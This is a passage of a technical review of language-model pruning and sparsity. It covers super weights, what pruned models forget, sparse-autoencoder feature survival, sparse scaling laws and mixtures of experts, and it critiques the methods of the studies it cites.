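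Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000. The same nine weights of OLMo-1B also produced the largest spikes in every one of 1,000 random passages of text, a kind of stability that most masks have not been tested for.

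In five other models, including Gemma-2-9B and several from the Llama 3 series, removing the two largest weights had no effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that not all language models depend on super weights in this way. Their test is too weak to support this conclusion because they chose the weights by size alone, while Yu and colleagues look for spikes in activity. Results from Llama-7B show that a weight can be larger than the super weight and hardly matter. The newer models may have super weights that nobody has looked for using activity spikes.

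The same problem affects their most surprising experiment. They trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B on a set of four-choice science questions, and accuracy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, about the level of guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix, accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.2%. Subramanian and colleagues describe the drop as a failure to train super weights, but Yu and colleagues list only two super weights in that model. The experiment does show that training only a model's largest weights can severely reduce its accuracy, even when training the same number of ordinary weights improves it.

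## What pruned models forget and which features they keep, 2023 to 2026

SparseGPT and Wanda can remove half of a large model's weights with little change in its average scores, but an average can hide the loss of a particular ability. If some abilities disappear earlier than others, the order might show something about how the model stores them. Researchers have studied these losses since 2023. More recently, they have also used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to compare a model's features before and after pruning.

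### Facts disappear before the use of context

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) compared models' ability to recall facts from training with their ability to use information in the prompt, known as in-context learning. They pruned OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, mainly using SparseGPT, and tested them on four kinds of task.

In the closed-book task, the prompt contained only a question, such as who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*. In the open-book task, it also contained a passage with the answer. A model could still answer from memory, so another task used passages with made-up answers and counted only those answers as correct. The last task didn't involve facts. The prompt listed 32 examples, each with four random whole numbers and a label that followed an invented rule, and the model had to label a new set of numbers.

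The table gives the highest sparsity at which the average accuracy of the four main models stayed within 5% of its original value.

| Task | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|
| Closed-book questions (TriviaQA) | 30% |
| Closed-book questions (WebQuestions) | 40% |
| Open-book questions (TriviaQA) | 50% |
| Open-book questions (NaturalQuestions) | 60% |
| Passages with made-up answers (DisentQA) | 70% |
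| Invented rule: linear | 60% |
| Invented rule: small neural network | 60% |
| Invented rule: decision tree | 70% |

The invented rules might have been too easy, so Jin and colleagues made the linear one harder by adding more numbers to each example. The pruned models still did about as well as the dense ones. Pruning improved OPT-30B's accuracy by 9.7% on the passages with made-up answers, perhaps because a weaker memory of the true answer interferes less with using the passage.

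Jin and colleagues conclude that a relatively small fraction of the weights is responsible for in-context learning, and that pruning might help locate those weights. Their own comparison with smaller models makes this less likely. Among OPT models trained on the same amount of text, going from 30 to 13 billion parameters reduced closed-book accuracy by more than 5%, while a model with 6.7 billion parameters did nearly as well on open-book questions as the one with 30 billion. In-context learning therefore seems to need fewer weights than recalling facts does, whether a model loses weights by pruning or never had them. This doesn't show which weights the dense model uses for in-context learning, and 40% of a 30-billion-parameter model is still 12 billion weights.

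They conjecture that storing facts takes a number of weights proportional to the number of independent facts, while a single general procedure might handle many kinds of in-context learning. Their results fit this idea but don't test it directly.

Their test of where the model stores facts is more informative. In LLaMA-13B, removing 60% of the MLP weights reduced accuracy on TriviaQA by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. The MLP layers have roughly twice as many weights as the attention layers, so removing 60% of them removes more weights. But removing the same shares hurt performance on the linear rule by similar amounts, so the number of weights is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and facts probably depend more on the MLP layers.

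Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) reached similar conclusions at about the same time in *Compressing LLMs*. They pruned Vicuna, a family of chat models made from LLaMA, and found that perplexity changed little up to about 45% to 60% sparsity, but accuracy on factual questions had already fallen by more than 5% at 30% to 35% sparsity. The pruned models wrote fluent, coherent text with wrong facts. These errors barely raise perplexity because most tokens in a text are not facts.

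Accuracy fell more gradually on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in more than 50 subjects. It fell further in the humanities and social sciences than in science and mathematics. Models with half their weights removed were still good at finding the answer when the prompt included documents that contained it.

#### Whether the knowledge is gone

A pruned model that can't answer a question may have lost the fact, or may still store it but fail to retrieve it. Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, reasoned that a suitable prompt should make a stored fact retrievable again, while a lost fact would require new weights. They trained sequences of artificial tokens to put before each question and compared them with LoRA, which adds small trained matrices to the model's weights.

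Hoang and colleagues' main results are for LLaMA-7B with its weights stored at low precision instead of pruned. The best trained prompts raised average accuracy on nine tasks from 57.6% to 58.8%, while LoRA raised it to at most 58.1%. On TriviaQA, the prompts raised accuracy from 33.0% to 36.4%. They conclude that compression displaces knowledge more than it erases it.

When SparseGPT had removed half of a model's weights, the best methods gained only 0.37% on average. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing weights puts a stricter limit on recovery. The larger gains at low precision would count as recovery only if the same prompts helped the original model less. There is therefore little evidence that pruned models still contain the lost facts.

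### Newer models and long chains of reasoning

Pruning also harms recall more than reading comprehension in more recent models. *POP* (2026) reports results for a method that removes whole structures rather than single weights. Removing 20% of Llama-2-7B lowered its score on questions about a passage from 77.4 to 76.5 and its score on closed-book questions from 18.9 to 9.8. With 40% removed, the scores were 56.4 and 2.0.

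How much knowledge a model loses depends heavily on which weights are removed. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with about 42% of its weights removed in regular patterns that suit hardware. Accuracy on factual questions fell from 50.6% to 0.2% with the 2:4 pattern and to 1.3% with a slightly looser one. When a language-model agent guided the pruning instead, accuracy was 25.2% at almost the same sparsity. Unlike in Vicuna, perplexity clearly reflected the damage, rising from 9.7 to 103 with the 2:4 pattern.

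Larger models still lose less performance when pruned. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing half of the model lowered the average score on short tasks from 72.1 to 66.5 for Qwen3-32B and from 65.4 to 47.6 for Qwen3-4B.

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before answering, and they are more fragile than short tests suggest. *SpenseGPT* includes results for Qwen3-32B with half of its MLP weights removed:

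| Test | Dense | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 75.6 | 68.9 | 6.7 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 65.5 | 53.7 | 15.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 85.5 | 75.4 | 49.9 |
| Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | 60.2 | 43.1 | 3.8 |

Wanda and SparseGPT were nearly equal on the short tasks in earlier studies, but here only SparseGPT leaves a usable model. Wanda's score of 15.5% on GPQA is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer. The 2:4 pattern that *SpenseGPT* examines may have caused part of the damage, but SparseGPT suffered much less in the same comparison.

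Pruned reasoning models often fail by repeating themselves. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that repeated the same few sentences until it reached its output limit at 70% sparsity, and repeated a single short sentence at 80%. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) measured how often a chain of reasoning stops making progress and starts looping. On a set of mathematics problems, this happened at about 10% of the transitions between paragraphs at 70% sparsity, roughly three to six times as often as in the dense models. At that rate, only about one chain in eight would get through 20 transitions without entering a loop.

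These failures seem to conflict with Jin and colleagues' finding that models can still use context at 60% to 70% sparsity, since a reasoning model works from context it has written itself. The length of the output may explain the difference. A model with a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each of 1,000 steps completes 37% of its chains, while one with a 0.2% chance completes 14%. An increase in the error rate that is too small to notice in one-word answers can therefore greatly reduce accuracy on long ones, so a collapse in reasoning doesn't show that pruning removed weights specific to reasoning.

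A pruned model's performance also depends on the calibration text, which is used to choose the weights to remove. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) used SparseGPT to prune a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to 50% sparsity. The pruned model solved 35.6% of a set of mathematics problems after calibration on web pages, 49.6% after calibration on mathematics prompts, and 66.4% after calibration on both mathematics prompts and chains of reasoning. The choice of calibration text made little difference at 20% sparsity.

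*OBC-Prune* (2026) improves the calibration further and keeps answers closer to their normal length, but its models still collapse at high sparsity. Light pruning can do little or no harm. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), GPT-4o rated the reasoning of a model with 20% of its weights removed slightly above the original's.

Pruned models are harder to interpret because what they forget depends partly on what the calibration text left out. Two versions of the same model, pruned using different calibration texts, can therefore lead to different conclusions about which abilities need the most weights.

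### Comparing features before and after pruning

Test scores can't show whether a pruned model still represents its input the same way. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on models before and after pruning and looked for features that appeared in both. They call this the first systematic study of its kind, though *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* had already compared SAEs for original and compressed models. It found that an SAE trained on the original model worked only slightly less well on the compressed model than an SAE trained on the compressed model itself.

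Borobia and colleagues pruned three small models, Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, to as much as 60% sparsity, either by magnitude or with Wanda. Each sparse autoencoder (SAE) took the residual stream at a middle layer as input and kept only the 64 largest coefficients for each token. It had eight times as many features as the stream has dimensions, or 9,216 for Gemma 3.

Borobia and colleagues compared feature directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the pruned model's SAE were each other's nearest neighbour, with a similarity of at least 0.7, or an angle of at most about 46 degrees.

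In Gemma 3, 73% of features survived magnitude pruning at 20% sparsity, 52% at 30% and 1% at 60%. With Wanda, the figures were 84%, 67% and 17%. Borobia and colleagues also sorted the features of each dense model into five equal groups by how often they were active. The most surprising result was that the rarest features survived best. The next table compares the rarest and most frequent groups and gives the perplexity of each model.

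| Model | Pruning | Rarest fifth surviving | Most frequent fifth surviving | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 30% | 76.0% | 14.6% | 64.2 | 333 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 30% | 85.2% | 35.1% | 64.2 | 822 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude, 30% | 26.5% | 13.0% | 410 | 2,359 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% | 86.7% | 55.0% | 410 | 489 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda, 30% | 95.7% | 56.5% | 17.7 | 20.9 |
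| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda, 50% | 91.3% | 22.9% | 17.7 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Magnitude, 50% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 17.7 | 2,583 |

In 11 of 17 comparisons, feature survival fell at every step from the rarest group to the most frequent. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning is more likely to damage frequent features because they represent generic information and share many weights, while rare features depend on more specialised weights. They conclude that pruning acts as a kind of feature selection.

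#### A possible effect of the random seed

Borobia and colleagues also trained several SAEs on the same model from different random seeds, and these shared only 1.1% to 3.9% of their features by the same test. The match between dense and pruned models was much higher, which the researchers take as proof that the changes they measured are real effects of pruning.

Two SAEs trained on the same unchanged model match on fewer than 4% of features, while SAEs trained on two different models match on up to 84%. Pruning makes the models less alike, so it can't explain the higher match. Something else must have kept the SAEs similar, most likely a shared seed. The paper says that comparisons across conditions use seed 0 as the reference, which fits this explanation, but it doesn't explicitly say that both SAEs started from the same random values.

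A shared seed alone could produce the result for rare features, even without pruning. An SAE's features start as random directions, and training changes a feature mainly when it is active. If two SAEs start from identical directions, a feature that is never active in either would stay where it began and count as a perfect survivor, although neither SAE had learned anything about it. The training procedure resets features that stay inactive, so this extreme case should be uncommon. But a rarely active feature gets few adjustments and may remain close to its starting point in both SAEs. Frequent features would move further and have more opportunity to diverge.

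Features staying near their starting points can't fully explain the matches. If most features did so, they would match however badly pruning damaged the model, yet almost none matched in Gemma 3 after 60% magnitude pruning. The fall in survival as sparsity rises may therefore reflect real changes in the model's activity. It is less certain that rare features survive pruning better. A simple control would be to train two SAEs from the same seed on the same dense model, using different text. If rare features matched best there too, pruning would not be needed to explain the pattern.

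#### Survival in models that no longer work

Borobia and colleagues write that Wanda consistently outperforms magnitude pruning, but their perplexity figures for Gemma 3 contradict this at three of the five sparsity levels. Perplexity was 286 with Wanda and 94 with magnitude pruning at 20% sparsity, 822 versus 333 at 30%, and 9,315 versus 4,472 at 40%. Wanda was better only at 50% and 60%, where neither model was usable.

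Even so, more features survived Wanda at 30% sparsity than survived magnitude pruning, so Wanda appeared to do less harm to the model's features despite doing more harm to its predictions. Similarly, 77% of the rarest features survived in a version of Llama whose perplexity had risen from 18 to 2,583. A model can therefore keep many of its features by this measure and still be unable to predict text. The clearest evidence that rare features survive better than frequent ones comes from Llama at 30% sparsity with Wanda, where perplexity rose only from 17.7 to 20.9. The question about the seed applies to that result as well.

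#### Whether the surviving features matter more

Borobia and colleagues then asked whether the features that survive are the ones the model relies on. They ablated the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched features one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In dense Gemma 3, the average change was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched. The two groups were almost as close in the other models, so the researchers concluded that a feature's survival does not indicate how important it is.

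The SAE's reconstruction error could be a simpler explanation for the two nearly identical numbers. Ablating a feature meant replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature, then comparing the resulting predictions with the original ones. If the original predictions came from the model running without the SAE, as the paper's description suggests, every measurement includes the reconstruction error. The SAE for dense Gemma 3 failed to reconstruct 37% of the variance in the activations, so this error is large. A single feature probably contributes very little by comparison, since the average feature is active on only 0.7% of tokens.

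In the paper's results, both the measured effect of ablation and the SAEs' reconstruction error fell in the two Gemma models and rose in Llama after Wanda pruning at 30%. This agreement is what one would expect if the ablation measurements mostly reflected reconstruction error, though three models are too few to settle the matter. A better baseline would be the model running on the complete reconstruction, with the feature still in place. Until someone makes that comparison, the importance of the surviving features remains unknown.

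### How far pruning can push an SAE off course

Gupte and colleagues avoided the problem of random seeds by reusing existing sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They tested how well SAEs made for dense models worked after those models were pruned. They also derived a limit on how much an SAE's reconstruction can deteriorate.

Suppose pruning changes an activation from $x$ to $x'=x+\delta$, and let $f$ be the SAE. The derivation assumes that the SAE is smooth, meaning that when its input moves by some distance, its output moves by at most $L$ times that distance. Pruning moves the SAE's target by $\lVert\delta\rVert$ and its output by at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert$, so the gap between them can grow by no more than $(1+L)\lVert\delta\rVert$. Averaging over inputs and taking square roots gives

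$$
\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert x'-f(x')\rVert^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-f(x)\rVert^2}\;+\;(1+L)\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert\delta\rVert^2 .
$$

SparseGPT is designed to minimise the layer error, $\varepsilon^2$. If an SAE's typical error is 1, $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, its typical error after pruning is at most 2.

This is only an upper bound. On Mistral 7B, the SAEs reconstructed activations slightly better after pruning with Wanda or SparseGPT than before. The smoothness assumption also excludes some common SAE designs. If an SAE keeps only the 64 largest coefficients, a tiny change in the input can swap one feature for another and make the output jump. Finally, the formula covers a change to the weights of one layer, but these SAEs read the residual stream, which accumulates changes from every earlier layer.

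#### The ranking of pruning methods

Gupte and colleagues tested Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, mostly at 50% sparsity. They measured both reconstruction, such as the share of variance the SAE explains, and whether ablating features still has the intended effect. One ablation test uses biased data, for example with only male professors and female nurses, and checks whether ablating gender features stops a classifier from using gender as a shortcut. A selectivity test checks whether ablating the features for one topic, such as book reviews, leaves recognition of other topics intact.

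Magnitude pruning did the most damage on most measures. In Gemma 2 2B, explained variance fell from 88% to 79% with magnitude pruning, 86% with Wanda and 85% with SparseGPT. The shortcut score fell from 0.284 to 0.182 with magnitude pruning, 0.250 with Wanda and 0.230 with SparseGPT. Under all three methods, the shortcut score fell by a larger proportion than explained variance, so reconstruction scores alone would have understated the harm to these experiments.

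The paper says this ordering holds across all measures and layers, but its detailed results include exceptions in three late layers of Gemma 2 2B, where the shortcut score was higher after magnitude pruning than in the dense model.

The theory also does not explain the ranking of the two better methods. SparseGPT had the smallest layer error in every part of Gemma 2 2B, as expected, yet Wanda scored better on eight of nine SAE measures when averaged over the layers. Layer error seems more useful for spotting a method that does severe damage than for choosing between two that do little.

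#### The middle layers

Gupte and colleagues found that SAEs for the middle layers degrade most. The percentages below, calculated from their results for Gemma 2 2B at 50% sparsity, show how far three scores fell in each part of the model.

| Score | Pruning | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Magnitude | −6% | −11% | −13% |
| | Wanda | −2% | −3% | −1% |
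| | SparseGPT | −3% | −6% | −3% |
| Removing a shortcut | Magnitude | −34% | −57% | −18% |
| | Wanda | −13% | −21% | −4% |
| | SparseGPT | −22% | −31% | −7% |
| Selectivity | Magnitude | −31% | −79% | −83% |
| | Wanda | −30% | −28% | −24% |
| | SparseGPT | −27% | −39% | −20% |

The middle layers tend to be the most sensitive to pruning, but this depends on the method and the measure. They are clearly the most sensitive on the shortcut test, and with SparseGPT they are the most sensitive on all three scores. With magnitude pruning, however, the late layers lost more explained variance and selectivity.

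The cause of this pattern is also uncertain. The layer error was lowest in the middle layers, so Gupte and colleagues infer that damage from earlier layers builds up there. But accumulation alone would make the late layers even worse, since they inherit changes from more layers. The researchers suggest that late layers depend less on earlier ones, but they acknowledge that their theory does not explain the pattern. They still used the pattern to improve pruning. When they pruned early layers less and later layers more, at the same average sparsity, the perplexity of Gemma 2 2B fell from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT.

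#### What a good fit leaves open

If an SAE trained on the original model can reconstruct a pruned model's activations, those activations can still be built from the old feature directions, but the pruned model may use the features differently. Borobia and colleagues applied a publicly released SAE for Gemma 3 to a copy of the model pruned to 50% with Wanda. The SAE missed only 2.4% of the variance in the pruned model's activations, compared with 1.1% in the dense model's, even though the pruned model's predictions were useless, with a perplexity of 34,020.

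Neither Borobia and colleagues nor Gupte and colleagues report whether a given feature is active on the same tokens before and after pruning. Testing this would require only one fixed SAE and the same text run through both models. A feature that kept its direction but became active on different tokens would pass the survival and reconstruction tests even though it no longer represented the same thing.

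## Large models built sparse: sparse pretraining and mixtures of experts

A pruned model is an altered copy of a dense one, so anyone who studies it has to ask whether the two still work the same way. A model that is sparse during training avoids this problem because there is no dense original to compare it with. The remaining questions are how large such models get and whether anyone has studied what they represent.

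There are two ways to build a model sparse. Sparse pretraining holds most of the weights at zero for every input. A mixture of experts keeps nearly all its weights nonzero but uses only a few blocks of them for each token. Sparse pretraining is still mainly a research topic, while *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) calls mixtures of experts the de facto standard for large language models.

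### A scaling law for sparse weights

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, derived one that includes sparsity. They trained 48 language models and 112 image models with different sizes, sparsities and training lengths. Each model was dense for the first quarter of training. Over the next half, they gradually removed its smallest weights, and the survivors then trained alone for the last quarter. The resulting law is

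$$
L=\big(a_S(1-S)^{b_S}+c_S\big)\,\frac{1}{N^{b_N}}+\Big(\frac{a_D}{D}\Big)^{b_D}+c .
$$

$N$ is the number of nonzero weights, $D$ is the amount of training data, $S$ is the sparsity, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term is the loss due to limited size, the second is the loss due to limited data, and the last, $c$, is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. Sparsity appears only in the bracket, which shrinks as $S$ rises but never falls below $c_S$. So for a fixed number of nonzero weights, a sparser model does better, with diminishing gains.

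We can measure this advantage by finding the size of the dense model that reaches the same loss on the same data. For language models, the dense model needs 1.59 times as many weights as the sparse model has nonzero weights at 50% sparsity, 2.16 times as many at 75% and 2.63 times as many at 87.5%. A model with 100 million nonzero weights at 75% sparsity therefore matches a dense model with 216 million weights. But the sparse model has 400 million weights if the zeros are counted, and a dense model of that size would do better still. Removing three quarters of the weights raises the loss about as much as halving the size of a dense model.

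Part of the gain may come from the positions of the zeros, which Frantar and colleagues note can encode extra information. At 75% sparsity, specifying which weights survive takes about 0.81 bits per position, or 3.2 bits per surviving weight. The same capacity lets a mask turn a random network into a useful one, but the scaling law doesn't show how much of it a trained model uses.

The bracket does not contain $N$, so sparsity changes the size term by the same factor in small and large models. This seems to conflict with the results for OPT, where larger models lost much less from pruning. Frantar and colleagues think the OPT trend reflects how well a trained model tolerates small disturbances, rather than how many weights its design could do without. SparseGPT compares each pruned model with its unpruned version, without retraining, while the scaling law compares fully trained models with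 each other. This explanation also fits the LLaMA models, whose perplexity rose by a similar proportion after pruning at 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Under the law, sparse pretraining needs long training to be worthwhile, because the model starts out dense and needs extra computation at that stage. Frantar and colleagues compared models with the same number of nonzero weights and the same training computation. They measured training length in multiples of the length that uses computation best for a dense model. For language models, 50% sparsity would become the best choice at a little under three times that length if hardware could skip every zero, and at about 70 times if it multiplied by the zeros as usual.

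### The average number of weights

Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, found a simpler law. They used the ordinary formula for dense models but replaced the number of weights with its average over training, $\bar N$:

$$
L=\frac{A}{\bar N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E .
$$

One study tested more than 80 combinations of pruning schedule, sparsity and training length. The best general schedule spent 25% of the computation on dense training, 50% on pruning and 25% on training the final sparse model. With this schedule, a model that ends at 80% sparsity has, on average over training, about 40% of its original weights.

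That figure is low because the percentages refer to computation, not training steps. Suppose a dense step uses 1 unit of computation and the whole run uses 100. The dense phase uses 25 units for 25 steps. During pruning, the model averages about half its original size, so the next 50 units cover about 100 steps. The model is then one fifth of its original size, so the last 25 units cover 125 steps. The whole run has about 250 steps for 100 units, so the model's average size is about 0.4 of the original.

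The final model has only 20% of its original weights but performs like a dense model 40% of the original size, if both train on the same number of tokens. This roughly twofold advantage is close to what Frantar and colleagues found at similar sparsity. Jin and colleagues' loss predictions were off by 0.016 on average, with the largest errors at 60% sparsity.

If the average determines the loss, the removed weights must have had an effect on training that lasted after they were gone. Lottery tickets in larger networks similarly depend on early dense training, since they work only when the surviving weights are reset to their values from slightly after the start. Jin and colleagues also found that pruning from the first step usually worked worse than waiting until 25% of the computation was done. But they never reset the weights, so their models are not winning tickets.

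### Repeated text and moving masks

Both of these laws assume a practically unlimited supply of new text. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, studied models trained on the same text up to 16 times. Their method, dynamic sparse training, keeps the sparsity constant from the first step but lets the mask change. At intervals, it removes some of the smallest weights and adds the same number of new connections at random positions.

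They measured how much a repeated text is worth in new text. If $U$ is the number of distinct tokens and $R$ is the number of repeats after the first reading, the effective amount of data is

$$
D'=U+U R^{*}\big(1-e^{-R/R^{*}}\big).
$$

A larger $R^*$ means repeated text stays useful for longer. The fitted value was 4.4 for dense models and about 6.9 at 50% sparsity. Sixteen passes over the same text therefore help a dense model about as much as one pass over 5.3 times as much distinct text, and a half-sparse model about as much as one pass over 7.1 times as much.

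With a fixed supply of text, Wu and colleagues found the lowest loss at 45% to 50% sparsity. Higher sparsity, around 60% to 75%, was best for matching the best dense model with the least computation. With 1.3 billion distinct tokens, the law predicts that a sparse model with 0.68 billion nonzero weights can match a dense model with 2.6 billion weights, using about an eighth of the training computation. That estimate seems to assume hardware that skips zero weights. They also predict results for models with 70 billion nonzero weights, far larger than any they trained.

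The sizes in the next table include the weights that are zero.

| Study | Largest model used to fit the law | Largest model in a further check | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frantar and colleagues (2023), language models | about 680 million | 2.3 billion, at 75% sparsity | 87.5% |
| Jin and colleagues (2025) | 468 million | over 1 billion | 80% |
| Wu and colleagues (2026) | 1.92 billion | 7.68 billion | 93.75% |

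Agarwalla and colleagues (2024), whom Wu and colleagues cite, also used sparse pretraining to make highly sparse Llama models. Researchers have therefore used sparse pretraining on models with billions of parameters, but not on models as large as the 176-billion-parameter ones they have pruned in one shot.

All three scaling studies focus on loss. Jin and colleagues also checked that matched sparse and dense models did equally well on other tasks, but none of the three studies set out to learn what the sparse models represent, and equal loss can't show this. Gao and colleagues did train sparse transformers for that purpose, which took a lot of computation. It is also unclear how much the final mask in dynamic sparse training depends on the method's random choices. Repeating a run with another seed and comparing the masks would be a simple way to test this.

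### Why scattered zeros save little time

A model with 80% of its weights at zero needs only a fifth of the multiplications, yet it may run no faster on ordinary hardware. Graphics processors are fast because they load long rows of neighbouring numbers and multiply many of them at once. If the zeros are scattered, a program must either multiply by them anyway or store the position of every nonzero weight and fetch the matching inputs from irregular places in memory. Fetching those inputs can take longer than the skipped multiplications would have taken.

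Storing the positions of the remaining weights also uses memory. If each weight takes 16 bits and its position another 16, a matrix with half its weights removed takes as much memory as the original. Positions can be stored more compactly, but the processor then has to decode them.

Jin and colleagues could not show any saving in practice because their program set the removed weights to zero and still multiplied by them. A run at 80% sparsity could therefore take up to five times the computation they estimated. This also limited the size of their models.

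Hardware handles the 2:4 pattern, in which two of every four weights are zero, better than zeros placed anywhere. Frantar and colleagues found that the pattern worked nearly as well as zeroing any half of the weights. A 2:4 model matched a dense model with 1.56 times as many nonzero weights, compared with 1.59 times when the zeros could go anywhere. With three-quarters of the weights at zero, the ratio was 1.62 when each group of four had to contain three zeros and 2.16 when the zeros could go anywhere. Most of the benefit of going from half zeros to three-quarters therefore depends on placing them freely, which current processors handle badly.

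### Choosing a subnetwork for each token

A mixture of experts avoids this difficulty by skipping whole blocks of weights. Each block is an ordinary dense MLP, which a graphics processor can multiply efficiently. In a typical layer with many experts, the model processes a token in these steps:

1. A router multiplies the token's current list of numbers, $x$, by a small matrix with one row per expert. This gives one score for each expert.
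2. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores.
3. It converts their scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, called gates.
4. Each selected expert computes its output from $x$. The layer multiplies every output by its gate, adds them up and writes the sum to the residual stream.

If expert $j$ computes $E_j(x)$ and has gate $g_j(x)$, the layer's output is $\sum_j g_j(x)E_j(x)$ over the selected experts. If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k$ is 2, the first two run, with gates of about 0.73 and 0.27. The next layer has its own router and experts, so it selects separately.

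Mistral Large 4, a recent mixture of experts from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion, or about 5.0%, are active for any one token (Mistral, 2026). At the preview in October, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported 49 billion active parameters. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model has 128 experts, and each step uses four of them plus one shared expert that always runs.

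Each token uses four of the 128 selectable experts, or 3.1%, but the active share of parameters is higher because every token also uses the shared expert, the attention layers and some other parts. If the selectable experts are all the same size, they contain about 1,030 billion parameters in total, and the parts that every token uses contain about 20 billion. Four selectable experts then contain about 32 billion, which together with the other 20 billion gives the published 52 billion. Mistral also uses four of 128 experts per token in the smaller Mistral Small 4, where 6 billion of 119 billion parameters are active.

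In each of these layers, the model routes each token to four of 128 experts, and there are more than 10 million possible combinations. The model therefore has no single sparse subnetwork. If tokens used the experts evenly and independently, a passage of 100 tokens would use about 96% of the experts in a layer, so all the weights have to stay in memory.

Fidelity is automatic for a single token, because the full model runs exactly the selected experts. But the subnetwork still has 52 billion weights, almost all of them nonzero. The control check is harder to pass, because an untrained router would also select four experts for every token. Sparse routing therefore does not by itself show that the model has divided its knowledge into parts. Whether it has depends on which tokens go to which experts and what the experts do with them.

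### What the experts specialise in

The name suggests that one expert handles chemistry and another French, but an even division of tokens among experts is no evidence for this. Developers often add a penalty during training to stop the router from sending everything to a few favourites. In the version that Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, use, the penalty is

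$$
0.01\,n\sum_{e=1}^{n} f_eP_e,
$$

where $n$ is the number of experts, $f_e$ is the share of inputs that go to expert $e$, and $P_e$ is the average probability that the router gives it. With 128 experts, the penalty is 0.01 if all of them get equal shares and 1.28 if one expert gets everything. The model can reduce it without giving the experts different kinds of work.

Chaudhari and colleagues therefore propose defining specialisation by the features an expert represents. In their small experiments, experts came to represent coherent combinations of features when the network had a suitable starting point, and in some cases one expert specialised in the most important feature. The need for a suitable starting point suggests that such specialisation doesn't always arise by itself.

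Most of the evidence for large language models is indirect. Lasby and colleagues review earlier studies in which models still did well after losing most of their experts. One study pruned a model to a single expert during fine-tuning and preserved its quality on a specific task. Another removed up to 80% of a model's experts without further training. If a narrow task needs few experts, the others may be specialised in something else or may be redundant copies. To tell which, one would have to test whether removing them harms other tasks.

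Lasby and colleagues also plotted the average outputs of experts in four kinds of model, using ordinary web text. In models with many experts, such as Qwen3, the experts' outputs differed more in late layers than in early ones. Lasby and colleagues interpret this as greater specialisation. The plots show that experts in late layers do different things, but they don't show what those things are. Chaudhari and colleagues say that research on mixtures of experts has mostly examined how the router behaves, and much less how the experts represent features.

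### Whether mixtures show less superposition

A mixture that can assign features to different experts may pack fewer of them into shared dimensions. Chaudhari and colleagues tested this by extending the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which compress a list of features and then recover it. They gave each expert its own small set of dimensions and compared the mixture with a dense network with the same total number of dimensions.

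In one example, the input had 20 features, each present 10% of the time. A dense network with six dimensions represented ten of them, and a mixture of three experts with two dimensions each represented eight. Any two features could interfere in the dense network, but features in different experts could not because the mixture used only one expert per input. Some features within the same expert still overlapped.

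A larger experiment used 100 features and 20 dimensions. The dense network represented the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell as Chaudhari and colleagues divided the same dimensions among 4, 10 and then 20 experts. When a feature becomes rarer or less important, a small dense network can switch abruptly between ignoring it, giving it its own dimension and making it share dimensions with other features. Mixtures changed more gradually, and the abrupt switches disappeared with more experts.

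The mixtures of experts had less superposition than the dense network but recovered their input less accurately. Their loss was 0.03 to 0.08 higher, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. This is what one would expect if superposition helps a network store more.

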